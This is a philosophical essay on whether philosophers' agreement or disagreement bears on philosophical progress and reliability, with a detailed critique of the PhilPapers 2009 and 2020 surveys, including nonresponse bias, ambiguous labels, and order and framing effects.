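No philosopher seems to have published a direct reply to Smith, but Bernáth and Tőzsér (2025), in *Would we recognize instances of philosophical knowledge?*, offer a way to resist her second premise. They ask whether the community of philosophers would notice if one of its members came to know the answer to a philosophical question. They concede that the available evidence should leave us agnostic about this, but argue that we are entitled to assume the community is at least minimally reliable, even with almost no evidence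 for it. Some philosophers defend trusting our senses in a similar way, arguing that we could not investigate anything if we had to prove our senses reliable first.

The comparison with the senses offers little reassurance. We have to rely on our senses, but we can easily set aside the opinions of most philosophers and consider their arguments directly. A community of astrologers could also claim to be entitled to trust itself. Minimal reliability is too vague to show that philosophers do better than chance on any particular question.

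### From disagreement to unreliability

Smith's argument would apply even if philosophers agreed about everything, but an older and more common argument for scepticism starts from their disagreement. Jason Brennan argued in 2010 that someone with no philosophical opinions, who wanted to gain true ones and avoid false ones, would have no good grounds for taking up philosophy. Philosophers disagree so widely, he argued, that studying the subject is more likely to lead to false beliefs than to true ones. Hilary Kornblith draws a similar conclusion from the contrast with science, where brilliant people working for a long time have produced answers that others accept.

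Simple arithmetic supports part of this view. The most popular theory of ethics in the 2020 survey had only 37% support, so if at most one of the theories is right, most philosophers are wrong about ethics. Some philosophers may be confident that they are in the minority who are right. Tőzsér has described the stance of a philosopher who thinks "I am the only one" to get things right. But Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work points out that if we heard someone else make this claim, we would think bias a more likely explanation than unique insight.

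Kornblith and others conclude that philosophers should give up most of their philosophical beliefs. According to Olson's *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, they reason that persistent disagreement shows that some philosophers are unreliable, and that since no philosopher can tell which ones, each has reason to doubt their own judgement on every philosophical question.

Olson thinks this goes too far. He imagines Bert, the first person to use the stopped clock as an argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Nobody has yet answered the argument, but according to the sceptic, Bert should still withhold judgement simply because it belongs to philosophy. Olson finds this absurd. He thinks disagreement elsewhere in philosophy gives Bert a reason for humility, since it shows he might be wrong, but does not defeat his argument.

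Olson is right about Bert, but Bert's case is unusually easy because the argument is a single counterexample that anyone can check, and no one has raised an objection to it. A physicalist today, by contrast, knows that capable opponents have heard the arguments for physicalism and remain unpersuaded. Olson thinks that people in this position should suspend judgement if they have nothing new to offer. His reply therefore works much better as a defence of new, checkable arguments than of familiar positions on the big questions.

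However, the argument from disagreement concerns the reliability of individual philosophers. It is a weaker argument against trusting the majority, which can be far more reliable than its members under the jury theorem's conditions. Brennan can be right that a student who takes up philosophy will probably end up with false beliefs, even if the most popular answer to each question is usually true.

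### If philosophers came to agree

The argument from disagreement would lose its main premise if philosophers stopped disagreeing. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, Lewis Ross describes a moderate position on which only disagreement makes it wrong to rely on philosophers' testimony, so deference would be "perfectly appropriate once the relevant experts agree". On this view, philosophy is like any other field, except that outsiders cannot yet take its results on trust.

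But people can agree for bad reasons. Olson mentions scientists under Stalin. The state had influenced their consensus, so it should not make anyone more confident in what they agreed on.

We can't dismiss experts' agreement just because we can imagine a bad reason for it. Researchers at Uppsala University note that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines often attribute the scientific consensus, without grounds, to sociological mechanisms that supposedly do not track the truth. A sceptic about philosophers' agreement likewise needs evidence that such a mechanism was at work.

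Someone who takes persistent disagreement as evidence that philosophers' methods are unreliable cannot consistently deny that agreement would be at least some evidence that they are reliable. Suppose the initial probability that their methods are reliable is 50%. Suppose also that the probability of philosophers coming to agree on a certain question within a century is 40% if their methods are reliable and 10% if they are not. The probability that their methods are reliable then falls to 40% if they still disagree after a century, but rises to 80% if they agree.

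A sceptic could answer that unreliable philosophers would be just as likely to agree as reliable ones, because fashion or hiring would lead them to the same views. The probability of agreement would then be 40% whether or not their methods were reliable, so agreement would be no evidence of reliability. But then their failure to agree would be no evidence of unreliability, and the sceptic would have to give up the argument from disagreement.

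## The view that philosophy can progress without agreement

Some philosophers think agreement is the wrong measure of progress, even if it tracks truth. Herman Cappelen compares the search for a philosophical truth to a search for a gold coin in a haystack. The search succeeds once one searcher finds the coin, whatever the others believe.

Dellsén and colleagues think this makes progress too easy to achieve, because one philosopher may advance while others regress. The comparison also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that philosophers come back from the haystack with different coins and dispute which one is gold, whereas people can usually recognise a gold coin. But Cappelen may still be right that philosophy can progress without agreement, depending on what progress is.

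### Four accounts of progress

Philosophers of science have proposed four main accounts of scientific progress, and Dellsén and colleagues adapt each of them to philosophy without choosing between them.

On the truthlikeness account, philosophers make progress when the theories they accept come closer to the whole truth. A theory can do this by being informative as well as accurate. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it captures more of the truth than "the Earth is not flat". So philosophers can progress by replacing one false theory with a better one. For example, the definitions of knowledge proposed after Gettier may all be false, but some are arguably closer to the truth than the definition he refuted.

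This kind of progress can even increase disagreement. Suppose that all philosophers accept a theory whose truthlikeness is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a fifth of them then switch to a rival that scores 0.7. The average rises to 0.46, although philosophers now disagree. If the rival had scored only 0.1, the average would have fallen to 0.34, and a survey would have found the same split.

On the problem-solving account, which comes from Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, a research tradition progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer or less important by its own standards. Its members can do this by dismissing a problem, as Newton's successors did when they stopped worrying about how gravity could act at a distance. Agreement counts for most on this account, because a problem is solved by a tradition's standards if everyone in the tradition regards it as solved. But the solution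 need not be true, and a tradition could progress just by loosening its standards. Philosophers who say they have solved a problem usually mean more than that their solution meets their tradition's standards.

Disagreement poses the greatest threat to progress on Alexander Bird's epistemic account, which equates progress with the growth of knowledge. Many epistemologists think that people lose their justification for a belief when enough equally able and well-informed colleagues reject it. If so, even the philosophers who have the right answer do not know it. Others reply that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable method produced it, whatever one's colleagues think. Agreement would remove any obstacle that disagreement creates, but it would not turn a false or badly supported answer into knowledge.

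On the noetic account, which Dellsén developed for science, people progress when they become better able to explain or predict something correctly. They do not need justification, and their models can contain deliberate simplifications. For instance, some philosophers study rational belief by imagining people with infinitely precise degrees of confidence. Nobody has such precise confidence, but the model helps explain how confident someone should be that two claims are both true. A philosopher could gain this understanding while everyone else disagreed, as long as the explanation was correct.

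So disagreement can do much to prevent progress only on the epistemic account, and then only on some theories of knowledge. But Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that even if a discipline can progress while its members disagree more and more, their disagreement can leave us unable to tell which developments are progress. This is a large concession, because to say that philosophers have moved closer to the truth about ethics, we have to judge which ethical theories are closer to it, and those who hold the other theories will judge differently.

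Olson argues that scientists are in much the same position. Physicists have not agreed on how to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, nor biologists on how life began, but it would be absurd to deny that they have made progress on gravity and life. He suggests that people also make progress when they better understand a concept, where it applies and which approaches no longer work. He adds that philosophical disputes often rest on agreement. John Rawls and Robert Nozick, for example, disagreed about how a society should distribute wealth, but both started from liberal democracy and the idea that individuals are free and equal.

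His examples show that a field can progress without agreeing on its biggest questions, but not that it can progress without any agreement. Physicists agree on what general relativity predicts for planets and light, which is a large part of why outsiders are confident that physicists have learned something about gravity. The common ground between Rawls and Nozick is weaker evidence of progress, because two Americans writing in the 1970s might have shared it even if it were wrong.

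### The case against convergence as an ideal

In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2024) argues against the pro-convergence thesis, the view that a philosophical community would ideally end up agreeing on its core questions. Even optimists about philosophy tend to assume this thesis. She thinks that in at least some areas of philosophy, widespread and lasting agreement at a late stage of inquiry would conflict with the aims of an ideal community.

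Helton asks us to imagine two communities, each with thousands of philosophers, centuries of history and many publications. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the fundamentals. They all think, say, that free will is compatible with determinism and that morality is a matter of maximising pleasure, and they argue only about which version of these views is best. In the second, philosophers never settle on anything for long, and some argue that they themselves do not exist. Helton finds it obvious that something has gone wrong in the first community, but thinks the second might be ideal.

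She then tries to explain this reaction away. One possible explanation is that people prefer what they are used to, but many philosophers are embarrassed by their discipline's disagreements and would like it to change. Another is that people are picturing a community that punishes dissent. Yet in an earlier draft from 2022, Helton reports that her suspicion persists even when she supposes that everyone thinks freely and that good arguments persuaded them.

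She offers another starting point to philosophers who do not share this suspicion: it is very hard to imagine good reasons bringing such a large and long-lived community to agree if its members used anything like our present methods. This seems no easier to imagine if the philosophers are more skilful. When philosophers began to examine what their debate about the nature of truth was meant to achieve, they did not settle on an existing theory, and some of them added a new one, on which there are several correct accounts of truth.

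Helton concludes that either agreement of this kind is a sign that a community has failed in some way, or our methods are so crude that no amount of skill in using them could lead an ideal community to agree. She calls the second option "philosophical primitivism" and finds it so unappealing that she would rather give up the pro-convergence thesis.

Smith's weakest step is her reliance on the suspicion about the first community, which has a simpler explanation. Anyone who knows real philosophers will think that centuries of agreement about ethics probably came from dogma or a shared upbringing. The suspicion may therefore be a judgement about why these people agree. If so, it is a reason to doubt that their agreement is informative, which Smith doubts on other grounds, but not a reason to think that agreeing is a fault. In principle, the suspicion should disappear once we suppose that good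 arguments persuaded the community, but people often find it hard to set aside what they normally expect.

The appeal to what we can imagine is not much stronger. Someone who could describe how philosophers would settle the problem of free will would already be close to settling it, so we should expect this to be hard even if our methods are adequate. Helton could reply that mathematicians at least know that a proof would settle an open problem, while philosophers don't even know what sort of thing would settle theirs. This is a good reply, but it supports primitivism, which may be true however unappealing it is. Colin McGinn accepts something at least as bleak, that evolution has not given human beings the capacity to solve philosophical problems.

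Her thesis is also narrower than it first appears, because she allows that applied ethicists usually do want to convince everyone and that agreement may be a proper goal in fields such as formal semantics. Research on the benefits of diverse opinions gives her little support. *Viewpoint Diversity and Its Epistemic Benefits* (2025) describes one case in which diversity improves the decisions of a group whose members share criteria for a good solution, so they all recognise the best one when they find it. Diversity is valuable in that case because it leads to agreement.

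### What agreement is for if philosophers don't rely on one another

Scientists use agreement to build on one another's results as well as to judge whether those results are true. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* in July 2026, asks why philosophers divide their work as scientists do even though philosophers distrust one another's findings. A consequentialist, for example, needs to know which goods make a life go well, whether people benefit from goods they do not enjoy, and how to measure and add up the benefits. Nobody could work through all the papers on these questions alone. But if philosophers will not take any answer on trust, even complete agreement on one question does little to help anyone answer the next.

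Ross sees a danger of absurdity for individual philosophers, who spend years on papers that few people read or rely on, and for the profession that organises their work this way. His solution is to look for progress in smaller research communities, whose members share enough assumptions to trust one another. For example, a social choice theorist can reasonably accept a colleague's proof without checking it, and someone who compares health policies by their effects on welfare does not need to ask first whether lying is always wrong.

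He argues that such a community could know the answer to a big question even if the rest of the profession rejected it. Its members would be lucky to have joined the right community, but this kind of luck does not rule out knowledge. A child who happens to go to a school that teaches science rather than creationism still knows the science. On this view, philosophers may already have answered many of the big questions.

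This explains the division of labour, but it has a serious drawback, as Ross recognises. If five communities of equal size give incompatible answers to a question, at least 80% of the researchers are working on a mistaken programme. They can hope that their work will help others to succeed, which Ross calls a consolation prize. Outsiders are hardly better off, because they cannot tell which community has the answer.

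Using agreement as a basis for further work also conflicts with using it as evidence. When members of a community accept a result on trust, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the word of the colleague who proved it. Philosophers usually refuse to defer to one another, which wastes effort but helps to keep their judgements independent. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, similarly recommends that philosophers should reach their views by "insulated" reasoning, which sets aside the fact that others disagree. If they all reasoned this way and still agreed, their agreement would be better evidence than if they had made allowances for one another's opinions.

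Beebee (2025), in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, doubts that philosophers' opinions matter much. She thinks that philosophical research exists to produce viable theories for public use, and that philosophers can sincerely defend a theory without believing it. They only need to be committed to it, which involves taking responsibility for answering objections. They may do so because they find the theory beautiful, or because the topic is fashionable and will get them published. If she is right, we can't infer from thirty articles in favour of a theory that thirty people believe it.

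### A question that philosophers understand better but do not settle

Van Inwagen's dispute with Lewis about free will is a good test of whether progress requires agreement. Van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past. We control neither, so we can never do anything other than what we do. Lewis replied in 1981 that this argument confuses two abilities. Suppose determinism is true and a woman who kept her hand down could have raised it. If she had raised it, something would have happened that the actual laws rule out. But this does not mean she could have broken a law of nature the way she could break a window.

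Both sides of the debate over whether free will and determinism are compatible now know much more precisely what they disagree about. Van Inwagen called Lewis's paper the finest essay ever written in defence of the view that they are compatible, but he still rejected that view.

Suppose philosophers go on like this for a century and remain evenly divided. On the problem-solving account, they have progressed, because they have dealt with many smaller problems even though the largest remains. On the truthlikeness account, they may have. If the truthlikeness of one side's theory rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 0.7, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.6 without anyone changing sides. But both theories could equally have become less truthlike while the split stayed even.

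The epistemic and noetic accounts give less encouraging results. Philosophers on both sides know more about what each answer commits them to, but perhaps none of them knows whether free will is compatible with determinism. Because understanding requires correct explanations, two groups that explain free action in incompatible ways cannot both understand it. They all understand the dispute better, which is a real achievement but does not answer the question they began with.

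Progress without agreement may satisfy someone who is merely curious, but a legislator may have to decide whether prison sentences should include extra years simply because offenders deserve to suffer. Whether anyone deserves this depends partly on whether people have free will. Beebee says that those who consult philosophers should want to learn how to think about an issue, not what to think. This is reasonable advice for someone who has time to reflect, but the legislator has to vote, and even abstaining helps decide which law will be in force.

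Critics of this third view may underestimate how useful a map of the options can be to her. If every plausible position has the same practical implications, she does not need to know which one is true. If the implications differ, she can compare how bad each mistake would be. Suppose she thinks it ten times worse to impose years of undeserved suffering than to leave out years that an offender deserved. She should then add the years only if the probability that offenders deserve them is above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

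But the map does not give that probability. She has to weigh the arguments herself or treat philosophers' opinions as evidence, and to use their opinions she needs to know how informative their agreement is. If she starts at 50%, only evidence with a likelihood ratio above 10 would justify adding the years. A ratio of 1.75, like that of the panel imagined earlier, would raise her probability only to 64%.

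## How much philosophers agree, and how far the surveys can be trusted

A legislator who wanted to use philosophers' opinions about free will as evidence would first have to know what those opinions are. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59% of respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought we have no free will. So a majority of respondents agree about free will, and van Inwagen is in the minority. But the legislator can rely on the 59% figure only if the respondents resemble the philosophers who did not reply, and if their answers did not depend too much on how and when they were asked.

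### The two surveys

In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments to answer 30 philosophical questions online. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report in *What do philosophers believe?* that 931 of them, or 47%, did so. Of the 99 departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. The organisers took most of the departments from a well-known ranking of doctoral programmes and added ten others that they thought comparably strong in analytic philosophy.

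The 2020 survey, the most recent that PhilPapers lists, was much larger. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular faculty of every philosophy department that offered a bachelor's degree and had at least four members. Elsewhere they invited philosophers who had published in English. They asked everyone 40 main questions. There were also 60 additional questions, many of them more specialised, and each went to a random sixth of the respondents. Respondents could choose to answer the rest, and 925 answered all 100.

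Each question consisted of a topic and a few labels, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?". Respondents could accept a position, lean towards it or choose from a list of other responses, for example that they were undecided, preferred an alternative view or found the question too unclear to answer.

The table gives some results from 2020. The percentages include respondents who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and exclude those who skipped the question or felt they weren't familiar enough with it. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer.

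| Question | Most popular answer | Rival answers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | Yes (realism): 79.5% | Idealism: 6.6%; scepticism: 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Would you enter a machine that gave you any experiences you liked? | No: 76.9% | Yes: 13.3% | 9.7% |
| Can we know anything independently of experience (a priori)? | Yes: 72.8% | No: 18.5% | 8.7% |
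| Is there a god? | No (atheism): 66.9% | Yes (theism): 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism): 62.1% | No: 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (physicalism): 51.9% | No: 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | Yes: 43.5% | No, it is subjective: 40.6% | 18.9% |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No (nominalism): 41.9% | Yes (Platonism): 38.4% | 19.7% |
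| Newcomb's problem: take one box or two? | Two: 39.0% | One: 31.2% | 30.2% |

In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer.

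Agreement is common among philosophers, but they have not reached consensus on any of the 40 main questions. More than half of the respondents endorsed the most popular answer on 24 of these questions, but no answer reached 80%. Four questions had an answer that reached 70%: the first three in the table and a question about science, on which 72.4% favoured scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it really is. On a fifth question, about the most useful philosophical methods, 70.9% endorsed conceptual analysis, but respondents could endorse as many methods as they liked.

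Philosophers agreed more on some of the additional questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. No general theory of ethics had more than 37% support, so philosophers can evidently agree about what to do without agreeing about what makes it right. Nearly all (95%) accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and 89% rejected the idea that particles are. These results support Frances's suspicion that the surveys find so much disagreement partly because they mostly ask about disputed matters.

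### What philosophers believe about their profession

Right after the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey" that asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues had answered. Of the faculty invited to the main survey, 216 took part. Excluding "other" answers, the guesses were off by almost 15 percentage points on average. On a question with two answers, an error of 15 points would mean guessing an even split when the actual split was 65–35.

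The group's average guesses were sometimes further off. Participants expected an even split over the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what they mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from sentences that are true because of how the world is. But 71% of those who took a side accepted it. Participants expected 67% to support scientific realism, but 87% did. They expected 68% to regard aesthetic value as subjective, but only 46% did. On three other questions, they also picked the wrong answer as the most popular.

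Participants underestimated the size of the majority on 19 of the 30 questions. They may think their profession is more divided than it is, but ignorance could produce much the same pattern. Someone with no idea how colleagues will answer may guess 50–50, which underestimates every majority. Wishful thinking explains little, because participants slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views.

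The metasurvey also offers some evidence about whether philosophers think independently. If they expected an even split over the analytic–synthetic distinction, a wish to side with the majority can hardly explain why 71% accepted it. They may still have followed their teachers or close colleagues, whose views they knew better. By 2020, they could also look up the majority view on all 30 original questions. When planning the second survey, PhilPapers (2020) decided not to repeat the metasurvey because the first results had become well known.

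Respondents in 2020 were fairly optimistic about philosophy. Asked how much philosophical progress there is, 42% said a lot, 47% a little and only 4% none. On an additional question about philosophical knowledge, 56% said there is a lot, 33% a little and 4% none. It seems odd that most respondents saw a lot of knowledge when no answer to a main question reached 80%. They may have been thinking of the smaller results that Frances collects, or they may believe that their own side of each dispute knows the answer. The labels "a little" and "a lot" do not distinguish these possibilities. Philosophers also have an obvious motive to think well of the subject they have spent their careers on.

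### Who was invited and who answered

Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey, so Bourget and Chalmers checked how the respondents differed from everyone invited. People who published mainly in metaphysics and epistemology, broadly defined, were over-represented. Their share of respondents was 1.54 times their share of those invited. The ratio was 0.73 for historians of philosophy, 0.77 for women and 1.12 for men.

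The organisers then recalculated the results, giving more weight to people from under-represented specialities and to women. Few percentages changed by more than three points. On the main questions, the largest change was in support for scientific realism, which fell from 68.5% to 64.7% of all respondents, including those with no opinion.

The largest change was on whether a contradiction can be true. The share who thought this impossible fell from 54% to 45%, but mostly because the groups given more weight were less likely to choose any of the listed answers. Among those who did choose one, the share fell only from 79% to 75%.

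People who volunteered for extra questions were a further source of bias. When asked whether they would choose to be immortal, 43% of all those who saw the question said yes and 40% said no. Among people who saw it as one of their 50 compulsory questions, 37% said yes and 44% said no, so including the volunteers made yes the more common answer. This problem does not affect the 40 main questions, because everyone had to answer them.

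Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. If the historians who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it, counting those who accepted more heavily does not help. How much this matters depends on the size of the majority. Of the respondents who took a side on the external world, about 87% were realists. Realism would lack a majority among everyone invited only if fewer than 39% of non-respondents were realists, assuming that they took sides as often, and that is hard to believe. The corresponding figure for physicalism is 62%, and its majority would disappear if fewer than 46% of non-respondents were physicalists. Nobody can rule out this much smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents.

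The choice of whom to invite affected some results more than the choice of whether to answer. For comparisons with 2009, Bourget and Chalmers separately reported the 2020 answers from 100 leading departments. There, 74% of respondents were atheists and 57% physicalists, compared with 66% and 50% of all respondents. (These figures include people with no opinion, so they are a little lower than those in the table.)

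The results on ethics differed even more strikingly. Among all respondents, 24% chose virtue ethics as their only theory, 21% consequentialism and 19% deontology. At the leading departments the order was reversed, with deontology at 22%, consequentialism at 21% and virtue ethics at 18%. This is a problem for anyone applying List and Goodin's version of the jury theorem, because the result would favour virtue ethics or deontology depending on which departments the organisers invited. One could try to decide which philosophers are better judges, but not from the percentages alone.

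### What the labels conceal

Most of the majorities in 2009 depended on people who only leaned towards an answer. Physicalism had 56.5% support, but just 34.6% accepted it outright. More than half accepted an answer outright on only three of the 30 questions: 62% accepted atheism, 61% accepted realism about the external world and 51% accepted that there is a priori knowledge. Similarly, 40% favoured contextualism, the view that whether we can correctly say someone "knows" something depends on the context in which we say it, but only 12% accepted it outright.

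Leanings can still be evidence, since in Condorcet's theorem a hesitant vote counts as much as a confident one. But people with no firm view may be more likely to lean towards whatever they have heard most often, which would make their votes less independent than those of people who have worked through the arguments.

Many respondents chose none of the positions on offer. The 2009 percentages still included people who had skipped a question or did not know the topic. That year, 58% gave some other answer to a question about the nature of time, and more than half of these said they were not familiar enough with it. On whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason, 37% gave another answer, including 11% who preferred an intermediate view, 10% who found the question too unclear and 6% who accepted both positions. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain these answers, because specialists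 in the relevant area were especially likely to reject the choice.

For the 2020 results, the organisers removed people who were unfamiliar with a question before calculating the main percentages. This made little difference on most questions. Support for realism about the external world is 79.5% without these people and 78.6% with them. But about 40% of respondents skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer. If we count them, support for taking both boxes falls from 39.0% to 23.4%.

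When measuring agreement on Newcomb's problem, it is right to leave out philosophers who don't know it, since people who have never thought about a problem can't tell us anything about its solution. Whether or not they are included, 418 philosophers would take both boxes and 334 would take one. But a reader told that 39% of philosophers would take both boxes may not realise that the figure covers only those who knew the problem.

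It is less clear how to treat the remaining "other" answers, which come from people who are undecided, hold a view that was not on the list or reject the question, among others. The share of philosophers who favour physicalism is 52% if all these answers are included in the total and 62% if they are all excluded, as in the jury theorem calculation earlier. If only people with an opinion should count, the right figure is somewhere in between.

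Broad labels can also make philosophers seem more united than they are. In 2020, 62% favoured moral realism. But when an additional question offered more specific views, 32% favoured a realism on which moral facts are natural facts and 27% a realism on which they are not. Another 21% favoured constructivism, on which moral truths depend in some way on what rational agents would agree to or value. Moral realists agree that there are moral facts but disagree about what those facts are, and some may think others' reasons for realism are mistaken. Their agreement can still have value as evidence, just as witnesses can agree that they saw a car while disagreeing about its colour. But someone who treats the 62% as a sign that moral realism is true should remember that no single version of it has the support of a majority of respondents.

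More surprisingly, 24% of respondents to Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey chose "justified true belief" as the correct analysis of knowledge, even though Gettier's refutation of that analysis is the one case that nearly everyone cites as settled. Another 32% chose some other analysis, and 31% thought that no analysis is correct.

Philosophers may agree much less about Gettier, the standard example of philosophical agreement, than textbooks suggest. But the option's label may also have misled respondents. In the planning document, PhilPapers lists an earlier version, "justified true belief plus fourth condition", which describes what many philosophers proposed in response to Gettier. Some respondents may have taken the shorter label to cover such theories, in which case the survey found disagreement where there is hardly any.

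Bourget and Chalmers knew that short labels are ambiguous, but they kept them because longer descriptions would have introduced their own ambiguities and required many more arbitrary choices. They also expected people to report the results as "so many per cent of philosophers are Platonists", whatever the wording of the questions. These are sensible reasons for using the labels to learn how philosophers describe themselves, but they give less assurance that philosophers who choose the same label believe the same thing.

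### How the order of questions changes the answers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people would switch the trolley but not push the man. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than as a side effect of helping them.

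Respondents to the 2020 survey saw the trolley and footbridge questions in different orders. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89.2% favoured switching if the trolley problem came first, but only 77.5% if it came second. The difference came almost entirely from people who would not push the man off the footbridge. Of these, 84% favoured switching if the trolley problem came first and 67% if it came second. Some of them apparently felt that, having just refused to sacrifice one person for five, they should refuse again.

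So the order of the two questions changed the answers of about 12% of these philosophers, or more if it moved some of them the opposite way. A large majority favored switching in either order, but on a question that divided philosophers 55–45, an effect of this size could easily change which side was ahead.

Psychologists had already found such effects in the general public, and some philosophers had replied that trained people would be less susceptible. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the "expertise defense" and notes that it is fairly easy to test by giving philosophers the same cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) did this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, comparing professional philosophers with two other groups. The order of the cases affected all three groups about equally.

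Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54% or 73% of philosophers judged switching the trolley and pushing the man to be morally equivalent, depending on the order in which they saw the two cases. Among ethics specialists with a doctorate in philosophy, the figures were 50% and 75%.

A larger experiment gave philosophers a better chance to resist order effects, but the order of the cases affected their ratings about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated the action in the trolley problem and in either the footbridge case or a version in which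 someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across all participants, switching the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally if switching came first and 56% if it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only about 100 ethicists,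 so the apparent difference between the groups may be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that order affects ethicists less.

The same experiment produced an even more worrying result. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 800 people and chose between two programmes. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people would die under the first. A similar scenario about a nuclear accident was also worded in these two ways. On the first scenario they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about saving people, and 79% when it was about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

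If the researchers had used only one description, they would have found that philosophers agreed. With the first, 68% chose the certain outcome, and with the second, 79% chose the gamble. Both majorities are larger than the one for physicalism, but if one programme is better than the other, one of these majorities was wrong. The description influenced all the philosophers at once, even though none of them had copied each other. This is the kind of common cause that Dietrich and Spiekermann warn about, and asking more philosophers would only have made the result look more secure.

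The philosophers may have been responding reasonably. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will die. If so, the two descriptions do favour different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario participants saw, but answers to that scenario moved towards those that people give under the opposite description. They add that philosophers who knew about this kind of experiment would have understood that the numbers were exact, yet the descriptions influenced them too. This is a good answer, though they allow that there might be another rational explanation.

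Most PhilPapers questions, however, ask about general positions rather than imaginary cases, and the evidence that order affects answers to such questions is much weaker. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect was 62% or 46%, depending on the order in which they read the cases. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. But the choice of cases did affect support for another principle. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them from a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

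Bourget and Chalmers looked for order effects throughout the 2020 survey. They found no significant effects in nine other pairs of related questions, such as those on God and on why the universe seems fine-tuned for life. They then checked all 9,900 ordered pairs of questions against a strict standard that about one pair would be expected to meet by chance. Two pairs met it, one of which was the trolley and footbridge pair. In the other, 80% of respondents thought that moral judgements can be true or false if they answered that question before one about whether any concepts are innate, and 61% if they answered it afterwards. This difference has no obvious explanation and may well be due to chance.

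So effects as large as the one in the trolley problem seem to be rare. Smaller ones could be common, because the strict standard would miss most of them. If 1,000 people answer a question, half in each order, and opinion is about evenly divided, the two halves have to differ by about 12 percentage points to meet the standard. An effect of five points would probably have gone unnoticed. Such an effect would matter little for atheism or realism about the external world, but it would be larger than the gap in support between nominalism and Platonism.

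### Questions that suit a survey

Questions in the 2020 survey had to work as multiple choice and be familiar to at least half of the philosophers invited. The organisers also wanted to cover many areas of philosophy. They consulted widely and published a long list of the questions they had considered and dropped. One was about Mary, an imaginary scientist in Frank Jackson's argument against physicalism, who knows every physical fact about colour before she first sees red. Another was about how much confidence people should lose in a view when an equally capable colleague with the same evidence rejects it. Its answers would have shown how many philosophers share van Inwagen's worry about David Lewis.

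These requirements favour old disputes with well-known names. A question becomes familiar to half the profession mainly by staying open for a long time, and it works as multiple choice only if each answer has a recognised label. Questions that philosophers have settled tend to be too unfamiliar or to seem too obvious to ask, and new or subtle questions lack recognised labels for their answers. In 2009, the organisers wanted to include the philosophy of gender and race and the history of philosophy but could not find questions that fitted the format. They also struggled to find one about political philosophy, because "liberalism" means different things in different countries. The same requirements kept questions from non-Western and non-analytic traditions out of both surveys.

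Personal interest also played a small part in the choice of questions. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers allowed themselves one "pet question" each, on perception and on zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Neither choice did any harm, but the 30 questions are not a representative sample of philosophy. A figure such as "agreement on 24 of 40 questions" depends at least as much on which questions were chosen as on how much philosophers agree. The result for a single question does not depend on the rest of the list, and it is also what someone like the legislator needs.

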